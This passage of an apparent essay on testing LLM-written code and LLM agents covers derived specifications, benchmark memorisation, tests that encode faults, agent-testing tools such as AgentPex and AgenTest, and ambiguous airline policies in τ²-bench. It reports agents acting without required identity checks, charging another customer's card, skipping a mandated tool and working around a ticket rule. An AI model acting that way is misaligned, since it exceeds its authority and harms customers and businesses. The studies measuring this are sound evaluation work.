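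In the notation used earlier, the derived specification S depends on the implementation A and also on the model's general knowledge K. The chain from the owner's wishes W becomes:

W → (A, K) → S

The data-processing inequality still holds, but the limit is now I(W; S) ≤ I(W; A, K). The description can contain more information about W than the implementation does, provided that K contains some of it. The original argument ruled out this second link to the intent. The extraction was also deliberately unfaithful to the code. The prompt warned the model not to quote the code because it might be buggy. A faithful summary of StringUtils.equals would have included the wrong answer for StringBuilder.

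Other experiments support the part of this explanation about names. *When Names Disappear* (2025) reports that replacing the names of variables and methods, while leaving the program's structure alone, strongly impaired models' summaries of what the code was for. With the original names, GPT-4o had correctly recognised a Minesweeper game and described its winning conditions. Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, found that models predicted expected results up to 15.40% better when tests had names chosen by developers rather than generated by EvoSuite.

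Names can also mislead. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 kept wrong but plausible names when it reconstructed deliberately obscured programs. If the shop's code set a constant called STANDARD_REFUND_LIMIT to 1,000, the name would make the mistake look more official. A clear name may also have no effect on the test a model writes. In *Design choices made by LLM-based test generators prevent them from finding bugs* (2024), Mathews and Nagappan gave GitHub Copilot a function called find_sum that mistakenly adds 1 to the sum of two numbers. Copilot wrote a test requiring the sum of 1 and 2 to be 4.

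None of this helps much with rules specific to one owner, such as the shop's refund limit. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation with private or highly specialised software, where a model may lack the relevant knowledge and invent an intention nobody had.

### Could the models have remembered the answers?

Defects4J has been public since 2014, so the models may have seen the corrected programs in training. Ramos, Canelas and colleagues compared several collections of bugs in *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?* (2024) and found the strongest signs of memorisation in Defects4J. They gave models part of a corrected file and checked whether the next five tokens matched the original. CodeGen, an older model, matched 82% of the time on Defects4J, 34 percentage points more than on new programs. Llama 3.1, trained on about 30 times as much text, showed much weaker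 signs of memorisation.

Later work on program repair supports the same conclusion. *BloomAPR* (2025) reports that models could often recall the cause of a Defects4J bug and reconstruct its fix from very limited cues, though they rarely reproduced the developers' exact fix. *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) reports that all seven models became worse at repairing faulty code when it was rewritten without changing its meaning. Claude 3.7 fixed one bug in all ten attempts but failed in all ten on the rewritten version. The comparison included only bugs that a model had solved at least once in their original form, so a small part of the drop may be chance. The models may also handle unusual-looking code less well.

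Zhao and colleagues reply that replacing the code with a description is paraphrasing, which normally makes it harder for a model to recall what it has memorised. Yet the results improved for every model. This is a good answer to the worry that the models remembered the tests, but a weaker one to the worry that they remembered the fixes, because a model writing the description still saw the faulty code and could have recalled the correction then. Repeating the experiment with private code, or with faults that developers fixed after the models' training, would help to distinguish memory from general knowledge. In either case, the information came from outside the faulty method, though memory would be much less useful to the shop, whose refund policy was never in a public collection.

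Zhao and colleagues use the corrected version as the reference and count any visible difference from it as an error. This is sensible, since the projects' own developers made the correction, but the corrected version may still contain another bug. A test that found this second bug would fail on both versions and count as wrong. The developers may also have chosen one of several acceptable repairs, so a test that expected a different one could count as wrong too. The percentages therefore measure agreement with the developers' chosen fix, which is good but imperfect evidence of their intent.

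### Disputes about the size of the effect

Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis asked whether models capture what a program should do or only what it does. They tested four models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, on code from 24 Java projects. In one task, the models judged whether a given assertion was right, across all four combinations of correct or faulty code and a correct or wrong assertion. In the other, they wrote the assertion themselves. The models mostly captured the program's actual behaviour, and in some cases their accuracy was below 50%. They were better at writing assertions than at judging them, and the assertions they wrote detected slightly more artificial faults than those from EvoSuite, a test-generation tool. The researchers conclude that people need to inspect all such assertions.

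*Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared different prompts for 11 older models on short Python tasks. When the prompt contained a task description and correct code, 73.9% of the tests the models wrote were accurate. With the same description and faulty code, 47.1% were accurate. The description alone gave about 72%, so adding correct code helped very little, while adding faulty code lowered accuracy substantially. The descriptions came with the tasks, so they were independent of the faulty code.

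The same study included 41 tasks from real projects. On these, the models found 13.5% of the bugs when they worked from correct code and 7.1% when they worked from faulty code. The researchers started with almost a thousand tasks and kept only the few for which the models wrote any correct tests, so this 47% relative drop comes from a small and unusual sample.

Huang and colleagues measured how far faulty code misguides a model by counting the tests that pass on that code. On average, 34.8% of the tests written from faulty code passed, compared with 26.3% of those written from correct code. Zhao and colleagues object that most such tests would also pass on the corrected code. In their own data, about 62% of the tests written from faulty code passed on that code, but only 3.84% were misguided. Their criticism is right about the totals, but the gap between 34.8% and 26.3% is still some evidence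 that faulty code changes what models write. That gap could come from tests that don't trigger the fault as well as from tests that expect the faulty behavior.

The two groups' findings about stronger models also seem to conflict, but both could be true because they measure different relationships. Huang and colleagues found no strong correlation between how well a model writes code and how much accuracy it loses when given faulty code. The correlation of 0.90 in the later study is between two counts of tests. Neither finding shows whether today's models are more or less prone to the problem.

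Coding agents often test programs they have just written, and their own mistakes can mislead them. In the Python tasks, faulty code lowered the accuracy of a model's tests by 8.5 percentage points when the model had written the code itself, and by 17.1 points when the code came from elsewhere.

Giving a model the requirements avoids some of the problem. Ma (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, took ten bugs from Defects4J, wrote a business requirement for each by hand, and had five models turn each requirement into a check without seeing the code. The checks agreed more with the requirements than with the program. But Ma worked out the requirements from the developers' fixes, so they contained the right answer, which a tester would not normally have. Even good requirements may not be enough. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) reports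 that test suites detected at most about 30% of faults, even with explicit descriptions of the behaviour and inputs that triggered them.

### Tools that throw away failing tests

A test that reveals a fault in a program has to fail on that program, which is a problem for tools that treat every failure as a sign of a bad test. Mathews and Nagappan tried three tools on 287 faulty programs that students wrote for an introductory Python course. GitHub Copilot wrote tests without running them. CoverAgent and CoverUp ran their tests and kept those that passed and covered more of the code. CoverUp also tried to repair failing tests.

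About 68% of Copilot's test suites failed on the student's program and passed on the reference solution, and only 4% did the reverse. For CoverAgent, 60% of the final suites passed on the faulty program and failed on the reference. CoverUp produced a suite for only 91 of the programs, and 68% of those suites did the same. The models had often written the right test, but filtering in CoverAgent and CoverUp removed 470 and 400 tests, respectively, that would have revealed faults. Student exercises are easier than most real code, so the exact proportions probably won't carry over.

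The same thing happened with a real bug in SymPy, a mathematics library whose Morse code table had the wrong entry for the digit 1 from January 2016 to May 2019. Both filtering tools threw away their tests for that digit, so the finished test suite contained no sign of the bug.

Repairing tests causes a similar problem. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues sent error messages back to the models so that they could revise their tests. After three rounds, the models working from faulty code had added about 32 misguided tests and 18 effective ones, while those working from descriptions had added 18 misguided and 36 effective ones.

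Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, examined what happens after a project accepts such tests. They took 145 changes developers had made to SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three large Python projects, and inserted small faults into the changed code. They kept only faults that the project's own tests missed and that a model could write a test to detect. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote a regression test for each faulty change and revised it up to six times to make it pass and cover the changed lines.

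Between 8.4% and 16.9% of the tests, depending on the project, were misguided, or what Charoosaei and colleagues call fault-enforcing. For example, one inserted fault in SciPy reversed a check for a missing setting, and the model's test then required an ordinary call with default settings to raise an error. Only 2.4% to 4.8% of the tests revealed the fault, and a normal tool would have discarded them because they were still failing after the last allowed revision.

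The researchers next put the same faults into later versions of each project. By the end of the history they studied, 83% to 91% of the fault-enforcing tests still passed only on the faulty code. Almost all the others no longer did because someone had rewritten the relevant code. The tests last because nothing draws attention to them until someone fixes the fault. The test then fails on the correct code, and a developer has to work out whether the fix or the test is wrong. The faults were artificial, so real mistakes might give different percentages.

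### Hardening and catching tests

Part of the difficulty is that people use the word "test" for two different jobs. Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta (2025), in *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing*, separate them. A hardening test passes on the current revision R of a program and would rightly fail on some faulty successor. A catching test fails on R itself. Both definitions have a strong form that also requires the present result to be right:

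- t is a strong hardening test if it is a hardening test and Oracle_R(t) = pass.
- t is a strong catching test if Fails_R(t) and Oracle_R(t) = fail.

Oracle_R(t) is the result that test t should give on R. The paper's example is a product record whose list of suppliers should start empty. In Python, a test that only checks that there are no suppliers will pass whether the list is empty or missing. If the current program wrongly leaves the list out, the test passes when it should fail. It may still catch a later mistake that fills the list with suppliers, so it is a hardening test but not a strong one.

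Most test generators produce hardening tests, which are required to pass on the current revision. This requirement leads to what Harman and colleagues call the "Regression Only Trap", in which tests cannot find a fault that is already there. Catching tests avoid the trap, but someone must then decide whether each failure is justified. The definitions do not specify how to determine Oracle_R(t). Harman and colleagues reject the usual assumption that every program has a single true oracle, because engineers' expectations may differ. They suggest that, for practical purposes, whoever made the change can decide, which in the shop would be the person who typed 1,000 into the prompt.

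Meta has used catching tests on its own systems since September 2025. Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, describe a method that works in these steps:

1. A model infers the purpose of a proposed change from its code, title and summary.
2. It lists mistakes that someone pursuing this purpose might make.
3. It inserts each mistake into the previous version of the program.
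4. It writes tests that pass on the previous version and fail on the one with the mistake.
5. The system runs these tests on the proposed change and looks for failures.

This method produced at least one failing test for 7.9% of the changes. A simpler method, which treated the change itself as the mistake and ignored its purpose, did so for 4.0%. After filtering out likely false alarms, the researchers asked 41 engineers whether the change in behaviour was intended. Eight confirmed a real fault, and four of those faults would have caused serious failures. This 19.5% success rate is far below the 80% target that Harman and colleagues had proposed, but engineers needed only a few minutes to dismiss a false alarm.

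The title and summary of a code change give evidence of its purpose that a comparison with the old version lacks. If an engineer writes "set refund limit to 100" above code that sets it to 1,000, the mismatch can reveal the mistake. If the engineer misheard the owner, the title and the code will both have 1,000, and the inferred purpose will also be wrong.

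## Agents judged by rules taken from their own prompts

A tester can look for evidence of code's purpose in its names, comments and change titles. For an agent, most of this evidence is in the system prompt, which is also part of what the tester is checking. Researchers have still built several tools that extract rules from prompts and test agents against them. They differ in how much information they add from outside the agent, which largely determines the faults they can find.

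### Compliance with a single prompt

Sharma, de Halleux and colleagues (2025), in *PromptPex*, describe a tool for testing prompts that work like small programs. One of their examples gives a model a sentence and a word from it, and asks for the tag of the word's part of speech, such as NN for a noun. PromptPex tests such a prompt in these steps:

1. A language model works out what counts as valid input, here a sentence and a single word from it.
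2. It extracts rules for the output, such as "return only the tag".
3. It inverts each rule. The opposite of this one would require the tag together with its full name.
4. It writes valid inputs for both the rules and their opposites. The inverted rules lead to harder inputs, such as the word "play", which can be a noun or a verb.
5. The model under test answers, and another model judges whether the answer complies with the prompt.

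Across 22 prompts and four models, these tests provoked more violations than tests a language model wrote without first extracting rules. The tests from inverted rules provoked the most.

Sharma and colleagues state that the judge checks whether an output complies with the prompt, not whether it is correct. The judge isn't given the input, so it would accept a verb tag for a noun, provided the tag was on the prompt's list and the model added no other text. PromptPex can therefore miss an execution fault as well as a mistake in the prompt. Developers who want to test for correct answers have to supply those answers themselves.

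About 89% of the extracted rules had a basis in the prompt. The extracting model supplied others to fill gaps in the prompt. For example, a prompt for sorting news articles didn't say whether an article could belong to two categories, or whether the answer could include an explanation. Sharma and colleagues treat such rules as useful signs that a prompt is underspecified, but the model's guess is weak evidence of what the developer would decide.

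### AgentPex and the airline's rules

AgentPex, the tool described in *Willful Disobedience*, extends PromptPex's idea from single answers to whole conversations in which an agent uses tools. The conversations come from τ²-bench, a public benchmark in which simulated customers contact the agents of an airline, an online shop and a telecom company. Each agent has a written policy in its system prompt. The benchmark mainly scores the outcome, such as whether the database ends up with the right reservations.

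Sierra's *benchmarking ai agents* explains that people designed the original airline and retail policies by hand. For telecom, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes first building the tasks and their solutions, then having language models write a policy from these, and finally refining everything by hand. The telecom policy is therefore partly a derived specification. This does little harm to the benchmark's telecom scores, because they depend only on whether the customer's problem is gone. But a mistake in the solutions could easily have passed into the policy, and a tester who compared the two would not notice it.

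Besides extracting explicit rules, AgentPex predicts a plan and a final state from the customer's request. Language models then score the conversation from 0 to 100 on several criteria, and AgentPex combines the scores:

S = min( lowest score on a critical criterion, Σ wᵢSᵢ / Σ wᵢ )

The weights wᵢ range from 1 to 3. Taking the minimum prevents good scores on minor criteria from hiding a bad score on a critical one. AgentPex doesn't need anyone to write the right answer for each conversation, and checking a conversation costs about two cents.

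In one airline conversation, a customer named Sophia suspects that some of her seven reservations clash. The agent finds the overlapping flights and cancels two reservations at her request. The benchmark gives this run a perfect score of 1.0, while AgentPex gives it 85 out of 100. Four times, the agent wrote to Sophia and called a tool in the same message, which the prompt forbids. It also failed to look up the reservations again after cancelling them. That check came from the predicted plan, so the model may have based it more on general good practice than on the airline's rules. The 85 itself reflects four minor lapses of style. For example, the agent told Sophia that her itinerary "now makes more sense", although the prompt forbids subjective comments.

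Of the 58 conversations in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a perfect outcome, 48 contained at least one procedural violation. Most violations were again messages combined with tool calls. Some others were more worrying, such as the seven cases in which OpenAI's o4-mini changed customers' accounts without the required identity check. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

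The paper discusses whether disobedience is always a fault. An airline agent must use a calculator tool, but it sometimes does a simple sum itself, such as adding 248 and 259 dollars. If the answer is right, skipping the tool saves time and seems more like a benefit than a fault. The prompt doesn't distinguish commands the agent must obey from advice it may ignore, and the paper recommends that future policies do so. Until then, a tester needs to know why the rule is there, which the words "use the calculator" don't explain. If the airline only wanted correct totals, the shortcut is harmless, but if it wanted a record of every calculation, the agent has broken a rule that matters.

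Testers have treated one of these rules, which forbids combining a message with a tool call, in different ways. AgentPex counts every such combination as a violation. Quan and colleagues found that two agents broke the rule in 69.3% and 32.2% of ordinary test conversations, but left it out of their bug counts because it would have added the same violation to the count for every method they compared.

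Microsoft has also used AgentPex, which it developed, on conversations from its programming editor VS Code. Microsoft mentions both explicit and implicit rules when describing the tool, although the paper limits extraction to explicit ones. One example of a rule is that an assistant should answer "GitHub Copilot" when asked its name. The prompt is good evidence of intent here, because the company that decides the product's name also controls the prompt. It would be weaker evidence of a refund limit that a shop owner sets and someone else writes into the prompt, because the limit is more likely to be misstated when it is passed on.

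### Requests whose meaning the tester fixes

An agent can also misunderstand its customers. *INTENTEST* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025), later published as *TAI3*, tests for this with invented requests. It starts from the documentation of the agent's tools and sorts the possible values of each input into valid, invalid and underspecified. For example, a month given as a number is valid from 1 to 12 and invalid at 13, while "last month" is underspecified because it depends on the date.

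A language model writes a simple request for each class and records how the agent should handle it. It then rewords the request to make a mistake more likely without changing the meaning. A smaller model ranks the new versions by how difficult the original meaning is for it to recover, and the agent receives the hardest ones.

In one case, a user asks an agent to give a guest weekly access to a smart lock. The lock doesn't support weekly access, so the agent should refuse or warn the user, but it gives the guest permanent access instead. On finance tools, an agent built on GPT-4o-mini was given five attempts at each class of valid requests and made at least one mistake in 61% of the classes.

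The tester invents each customer, so the tester knows what the customer wants regardless of any mistake in the agent. But the boundaries between valid and invalid values come from the tool documentation, and Feng and colleagues exclude violations of business policy from their tests. For the shop, this method could show that the agent refunds the wrong item or misreads an amount. It would not check whether the 1,000-euro limit is correct, and if the refund tool's documentation gave the same limit, a refund of 900 euros would count as a valid request.

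### AgenTest and unstated rules

Some rules are so obvious that nobody writes them down. In an example from Quan and colleagues, Alice asks an airline agent to add a checked bag to a reservation that belongs to Bob. The agent adds the bag, charges Bob's credit card and reports success. The prompt requires the agent to identify the user, and the tool requires a reservation number, but neither requires the user to own the reservation. A tester who extracted only explicit rules would have no rule against this.

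Quan and colleagues built AgenTest to find such cases. It works in two stages, first collecting rules and then trying to make the agent break them:

1. It extracts rules from the tool definitions, such as permitted values and the order in which the agent must call the tools.
2. It extracts rules from the whole prompt, with a supporting quotation for each. It then checks every passage it hasn't quoted in case it missed a rule.
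3. It asks a language model what else a business of this kind would expect. The model considers each tool separately, including who owns the data it changes, and then the tools together. This can produce a rule against compensating a customer twice for the same incident.
4. It merges duplicates and removes rules that can't apply to the agent.
5. It splits each remaining rule into separate scenarios.
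6. It sets up a suitable situation. To test ownership, it picks a reservation belonging to one customer and has a simulated user with another identity ask for the change.
7. It varies the conversation, for instance by having the user miss a condition by a narrow margin, and checks the messages, tool calls and data.

The fifth step requires some logic. The airline allows a cancellation if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is for business class, or insurance covers the reason. If C₁ to C₄ stand for these conditions, the agent may cancel when C₁ ∨ C₂ ∨ C₃ ∨ C₄ is true. It must refuse only when all four are false:

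¬C₁ ∧ ¬C₂ ∧ ¬C₃ ∧ ¬C₄

A test that only made the booking older than 24 hours could wrongly fail an agent for cancelling a business-class ticket. AgenTest therefore creates a situation in which none of the conditions for cancelling holds.

Quan and colleagues tried this on the three τ²-bench agents. The table gives the number of rules by source, with each scenario counted separately after the fifth step. Two of the researchers judged whether the resulting rules were correct, and a third person settled their disagreements.

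| Source of the rule | Collected | Left after merging and removal | After splitting into scenarios | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 214 | 164 | 261 | 91.2% |
| Tool definitions | 109 | 68 | 68 | 100% |
| Model's domain knowledge | 160 | 137 | 222 | 80.6% |
| All sources | 483 | 369 | 551 | 88.0% |

Rules from domain knowledge were wrong more often, as we would expect when a model guesses what a business wants. One prohibited post-office-box addresses, though nothing in the source supported this. Still, the reviewers found four out of five acceptable, and rules from domain knowledge made up about 40% of the final set.

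The researchers ran the agents on two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash, and reviewed every reported violation by hand. Each number in the next table counts a broken rule once, even if it was broken in several conversations.

| Why the agent broke the rule | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the prompt nor the tool definitions stated it | 45 | 44 |
| The agent made no attempt to follow a stated rule | 27 | 32 |
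| The agent tried to follow a stated rule but misapplied it | 17 | 45 |
| Total | 89 | 121 |

Extracting only explicit rules would have missed about half of the broken rules on DeepSeek and over a third on Qwen. Unstated rules accounted for eight of the nine unauthorised actions like Alice's on DeepSeek and nine of the ten on Qwen. But most broken unstated rules were less dramatic and concerned invalid or unsupported values the agent passed to a tool.

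When an agent breaks an unstated rule, Quan and colleagues treat this as a defect of the whole agent, since a model can't be expected to follow a rule that nobody gave it. The builders could add the rule to the prompt or, better in Alice's case, have the tool check who owns the reservation.

Besides finding the rules, AgenTest had to vary the conversation to expose most of the violations. The DeepSeek agents broke 6 rules with a simulated customer who behaved normally, compared with 89 when AgenTest varied the conversation. The final database was also a poor guide to whether a bug had occurred, because about 60% of the conversations with a bug left it unchanged or in a state that a well-behaved agent could have produced.

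### How the prompt regains its authority

AgenTest also takes evidence of intent from the general knowledge its language model learned in training. This helps most where the prompt and tools leave something out. If the prompt or tools contain a mistake, AgenTest generally follows them rather than that knowledge.

This starts when AgenTest merges duplicate rules. If several rules place the same requirement on the same operation, it keeps the one from the tool definitions if there is one, otherwise the one from the prompt, and otherwise the one from domain knowledge. The order makes no difference for exact duplicates. AgenTest keeps rules separate when it isn't sure they are equivalent.

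Merging rules causes a problem when they look equivalent but are not. Suppose the language model infers that a shop would want a manager to approve large refunds, and the shop's prompt requires approval only above 1,000 euros, which is the wrong limit. AgenTest might merge the two rules and keep the prompt's version. It also transfers the supporting evidence, so the evidence for the sensible general rule would then count in favour of the wrong limit.

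Next, AgenTest removes domain-knowledge rules that use concepts the agent's environment doesn't define. Quan and colleagues give the example of a rule that all passengers must be "eligible to travel". The airline's prompt and data don't define eligibility, so no conversation could show that the agent had broken the rule, which is a good practical reason to remove it.

But a missing concept can be the builders' mistake. Suppose our shop's owner accepts returns for only 30 days, and the builders forgot to give the agent the delivery dates. The agent will refund items no matter how long ago they were delivered. A language model could easily guess that a shop has a return period, but AgenTest would remove that rule because the data contain no date to check, so the test would miss the fault.

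The reviewers' standard raises a similar problem. They counted 66 of the 551 rules as wrong, including 19 that contradicted the prompt or the tool documentation. One of the 19 forbade duplicate items in an exchange, and the reviewers were probably right to reject it, because the exchange tool explicitly allows them. But by the same standard, a rule requiring approval for refunds above 100 euros in our shop would also be counted as wrong, because the prompt sets the limit at 1,000.

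Counting all 19 rules as right would have raised the share of correct rules only from 88.0% to 91.5%, so the choice hardly affects the study's results. It matters more for a business, because a rule that contradicts the prompt could expose a mistake in the prompt. The benchmark's airline is fictional and has no owner who could say which rule is right, so its written policy is the best available standard. A real business could ask its owner about each contradiction.

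AgenTest therefore provides good evidence that a language model's general knowledge can find missing rules. It provides little evidence about finding wrong ones.

### Gaps in a written policy

Even a policy that people wrote by hand may not determine what the agent should do. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) examined the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench, checking whether each clause covered the situation, dealt with borderline cases and worked with other clauses, and whether it relied on unstated assumptions. It found 17 gaps where a competent agent could defend more than one action from the text. Fifteen of them were in the airline policy.

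One gap is in the rule on compensation for delayed flights. If a customer complains and wants to change or cancel a reservation, the agent may offer a certificate "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". It is unclear whether the agent must change or cancel the reservation first, or whether these words only describe the usual order of events. The benchmark's answer key was based on the assumption that no change or cancellation was necessary.

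In one run, GPT-5 followed the stricter interpretation. It changed the customer's flights and then issued a $150 certificate, the amount in the answer key. The run still scored zero because the key did not include the flight change.

People disagree about this clause too. The maintainers of a later version, τ³-bench, changed two such tasks so that the agent should not issue a certificate. *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a selection of 26 tasks from the original benchmark, leaves out tasks whose answer keys issue certificates without the required preconditions. It treats those certificates as errors in the key, whereas Cao considers the policy ambiguous.

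Seven of the 50 airline tasks depended on such gaps. Cao compared three models on all 50 tasks, with four attempts per task. The average success rate was 37% on the seven affected tasks and 51% on the others. Most of the difference came from GPT-5, which succeeded in 32.1% of its attempts on the affected tasks and 64.5% on the rest. The difference was about five percentage points each for Kimi K2 Thinking and Mistral Large 3, which could easily be chance with so few tasks.

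The affected tasks may also be harder for other reasons. Cao replies that harder tasks should hurt the strongest model least, but these hurt it most. This is some evidence that the gaps have an effect, though seven tasks are too few to be conclusive. Individual runs are more convincing because they show agents marked as failing for actions that the policy arguably allows.

The retail policy had two gaps, but neither affected any scores. One is that the policy lets an agent modify an order only once, without making clear whether a failed attempt counts. Code in the retail tools resolves such questions by blocking further changes. This makes the agent's behaviour more consistent, but it doesn't show that the business would want them resolved that way.

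τ³-bench revised 29 of the airline tasks, including all seven that Cao had identified, but left the wording of the policies unchanged. Cao's main example is the rule about basic economy tickets, which Claude Opus 4.5 got around by upgrading the ticket before changing the flight. The agent should do the same in one revised task but refuse the change in another. Cao describes these as opposite answers under the same clause.

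The contradiction is less clear than this suggests. The customer in the first task asks for the upgrade, while the customer in the second refuses any upgrade. Cao's proposed repair, which forbids the agent from suggesting an upgrade for this purpose unless the customer asks for one, would give the expected answer in both tasks. The stronger objection is that the policy still doesn't contain this rule, so anyone who writes a new task has to guess it from the old ones.

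Ambiguous clauses are a problem for every tool that turns a policy into separate rules. The model that extracts the rules has to choose an interpretation, and the resulting rule may look far more definite than the original sentence. An agent that interprets the clause differently will then fail a test based on that rule, even though nobody has decided which interpretation the business intended.

### What a judge needs to know

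Businesses often skip extracting rules and have a language model judge each conversation directly. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested this approach on 2,160 conversations from the airline and retail parts of τ²-bench. A judge based on GPT-4.1 mini gave the same verdict on 98.2% of conversations when it judged them twice. It agreed with the benchmark's own scoring, which uses the correct final data for each task, on only 56.2%.

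Where the judge and the benchmark disagreed, the judge was usually more lenient. It passed 92.3% of the conversations that the benchmark failed. In a typical case, the agent cancelled a reservation that the policy did not allow it to cancel, and the conversation ended politely.

To find out which verdicts were right, Im and a colleague labelled 120 conversations by hand, without seeing the automated results. They judged 55 to be correct in every respect and found 11 in which the agent changed data when it should have refused. Im then tried stronger judges and gave some of them the policy. The table also includes a much simpler check, which only compares whether the task called for a data change with whether the agent made one.

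| Method | Forbidden changes it passed (of 11) | Correct conversations it failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, without policy | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, with policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1, without policy | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1, with policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, without policy | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple check | 0 | 2 |
| Benchmark's own scoring | 0 | 9 |

Giving the weaker models the policy made almost no difference. With the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol caught every forbidden change, but it also marked most of the correct conversations as failures. A copy of the agent's rules was not enough to make these judges reliable, though 11 cases are a small sample and newer models may judge better.

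The simple check's perfect record is less impressive because Im counted a case as a forbidden change only if the agent had changed data in a task that called for no change, which is exactly what the check detects. A more informative result is that the check failed only two of the correct conversations. However, it caught only 24 of the 53 conversations in which the labellers found that the agent had made the wrong decision about changing data. In most of the other 29, the agent was right to make a change but made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time.

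Judging policy compliance was difficult for people too. Im and the colleague agreed on 74% of conversations after a second round, but much of that agreement could have arisen by chance. Marking every conversation as compliant would have matched their final labels 68.8% of the time, slightly more often than the simple check, the benchmark's scoring, or the GPT-4.1 mini judge with or without the policy. These results are what we would expect if the policy had gaps like those Cao found. Both labellers worked at the same organisation, so outsiders might agree less often.

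The simple check depends on one fact from outside the conversation, namely whether the request should lead to a change. The benchmark takes this fact from its answer keys. Im suggests that a business could record it for each type of request, which is much less work than specifying the full result. Our shop could record that the agent should not pay a refund of 400 euros until a manager approves it. The owner could supply this fact quickly, but a tester who copied it from the prompt would get it wrong.

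## Comparing separately produced versions and descriptions

A tester with no owner to ask can still look for a second account of what the agent should do and compare it with the first. Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* describes a man who buys several copies of the morning paper to confirm that a story in it is true. The copies will agree even if the story is false, because they all come from the same press. A rival paper that sent its own reporter would be a real check, since that reporter would probably make different mistakes.

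People can easily mistake copies of an agent's rules for independent evidence of intent. Suppose three language models each extract rules from the shop's system prompt, and all three lists allow refunds of up to 1,000 euros without approval. Their agreement is good evidence that the prompt contains this rule, but it adds no evidence beyond the prompt itself that the owner wants it. Notes from a meeting at which the owner explained the refund policy would be separate evidence, even if the note-taker was careless.

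### Pseudo-oracles and N-version programming

In 1834, when a "computer" was a person, Dionysius Lardner recommended checking a calculation by giving it to "separate and independent computers", preferably using different methods, as Avizienis recounts in *Software Fault Tolerance* (1990). Martin Davis and Elaine Weyuker applied this idea to software testing in 1981. Someone separately writes a second program, which Davis and Weyuker called a pseudo-oracle, to meet the same specification as the first. The tester then runs both programs on the same inputs and investigates any difference. Like metamorphic testing, this works without knowing the right answer in advance.

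In N-version programming, several teams each write a version of the program, and the finished product runs all the versions together and takes the majority answer. Avizienis, who began developing the method in 1975, explains that running several copies of one program would not help, because copying software also copies its faults. Under his rules, the teams may not talk to each other, and a coordinator answers their questions in writing.

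With only two versions there is no majority, but a disagreement can still be useful. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) mentions railway signals around Gothenburg that turned red whenever two programs gave different results. The shop could similarly refer a refund to a manager whenever two separately built checks disagree about it.

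Separate versions do not protect against a mistake in the specification they share. If the shop gave its mistaken prompt to two teams and asked each to build an agent, both agents would refund the lamp. Avizienis warns that omissions and ambiguities in a shared specification also push the teams towards related faults. One remedy is to write the specification twice. Knight and Leveson describe a project in which researchers mathematically compared two independent specifications and corrected the faults they found before programming began. In another project, one person wrote three specifications in three languages, but Knight and Leveson judged them independent only in syntax.

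### How much agreement is worth

Suppose that two sources each get 10% of the shop's rules wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong about 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the rules. If their errors are correlated, this happens more often:

P(both wrong) = p² + ρ · p(1 − p)

If two sources each have an error rate of p = 0.1 and the correlation between their errors is ρ = 0.5, both are wrong on 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5% of the rules. The correlation is 0 for independent sources and 1 for sources that always err together.

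| | Independent | Correlation of 0.5 | Copies (correlation of 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81% | 85.5% | 90% |
| One right and one wrong | 18% | 9% | 0% |
| Both wrong | 1% | 5.5% | 10% |
| Chance of a mistake when they agree | 1.2% | 6.0% | 10% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second source is still useful, since agreement lowers the chance of a mistake from 10% to 6%. But a tester who assumed the sources were independent would put that chance at 1.2%, about a fifth of the true figure. If the second source is a copy of the first, agreement leaves the chance at 10%, as the derived tests did earlier.

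The last row assumes that when both sources are wrong, they give the same wrong answer. This is always true for questions with two possible answers. If the tester asks whether a 400-euro refund needs approval and both sources are wrong, both answer no, and the tester sees only agreement. If the tester asks for the limit itself, one source might give 1,000 euros and the other 500, which would show that something is wrong. If only half of the joint errors matched, the 6.0% in the table would fall to 3.1%. Asking both sources for the limit is therefore better than asking them to judge a single case.

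### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Supporters of N-version programming expected that programmers who worked separately would seldom make the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested a precise form of this assumption, that the programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write the same program in Pascal without discussing it with one another. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and it produced 241 yes-or-no results for each input.

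Every program first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million further inputs and compared the results with those of another program, which had already run on several million test cases in an earlier project. Six of the students' programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply that two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight programs failed.

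Some of the shared mistakes came from gaps in the students' knowledge. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer because computers round numbers. Knight and Leveson didn't think the specification caused these faults. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that people make mistakes in the same places even when they work alone.

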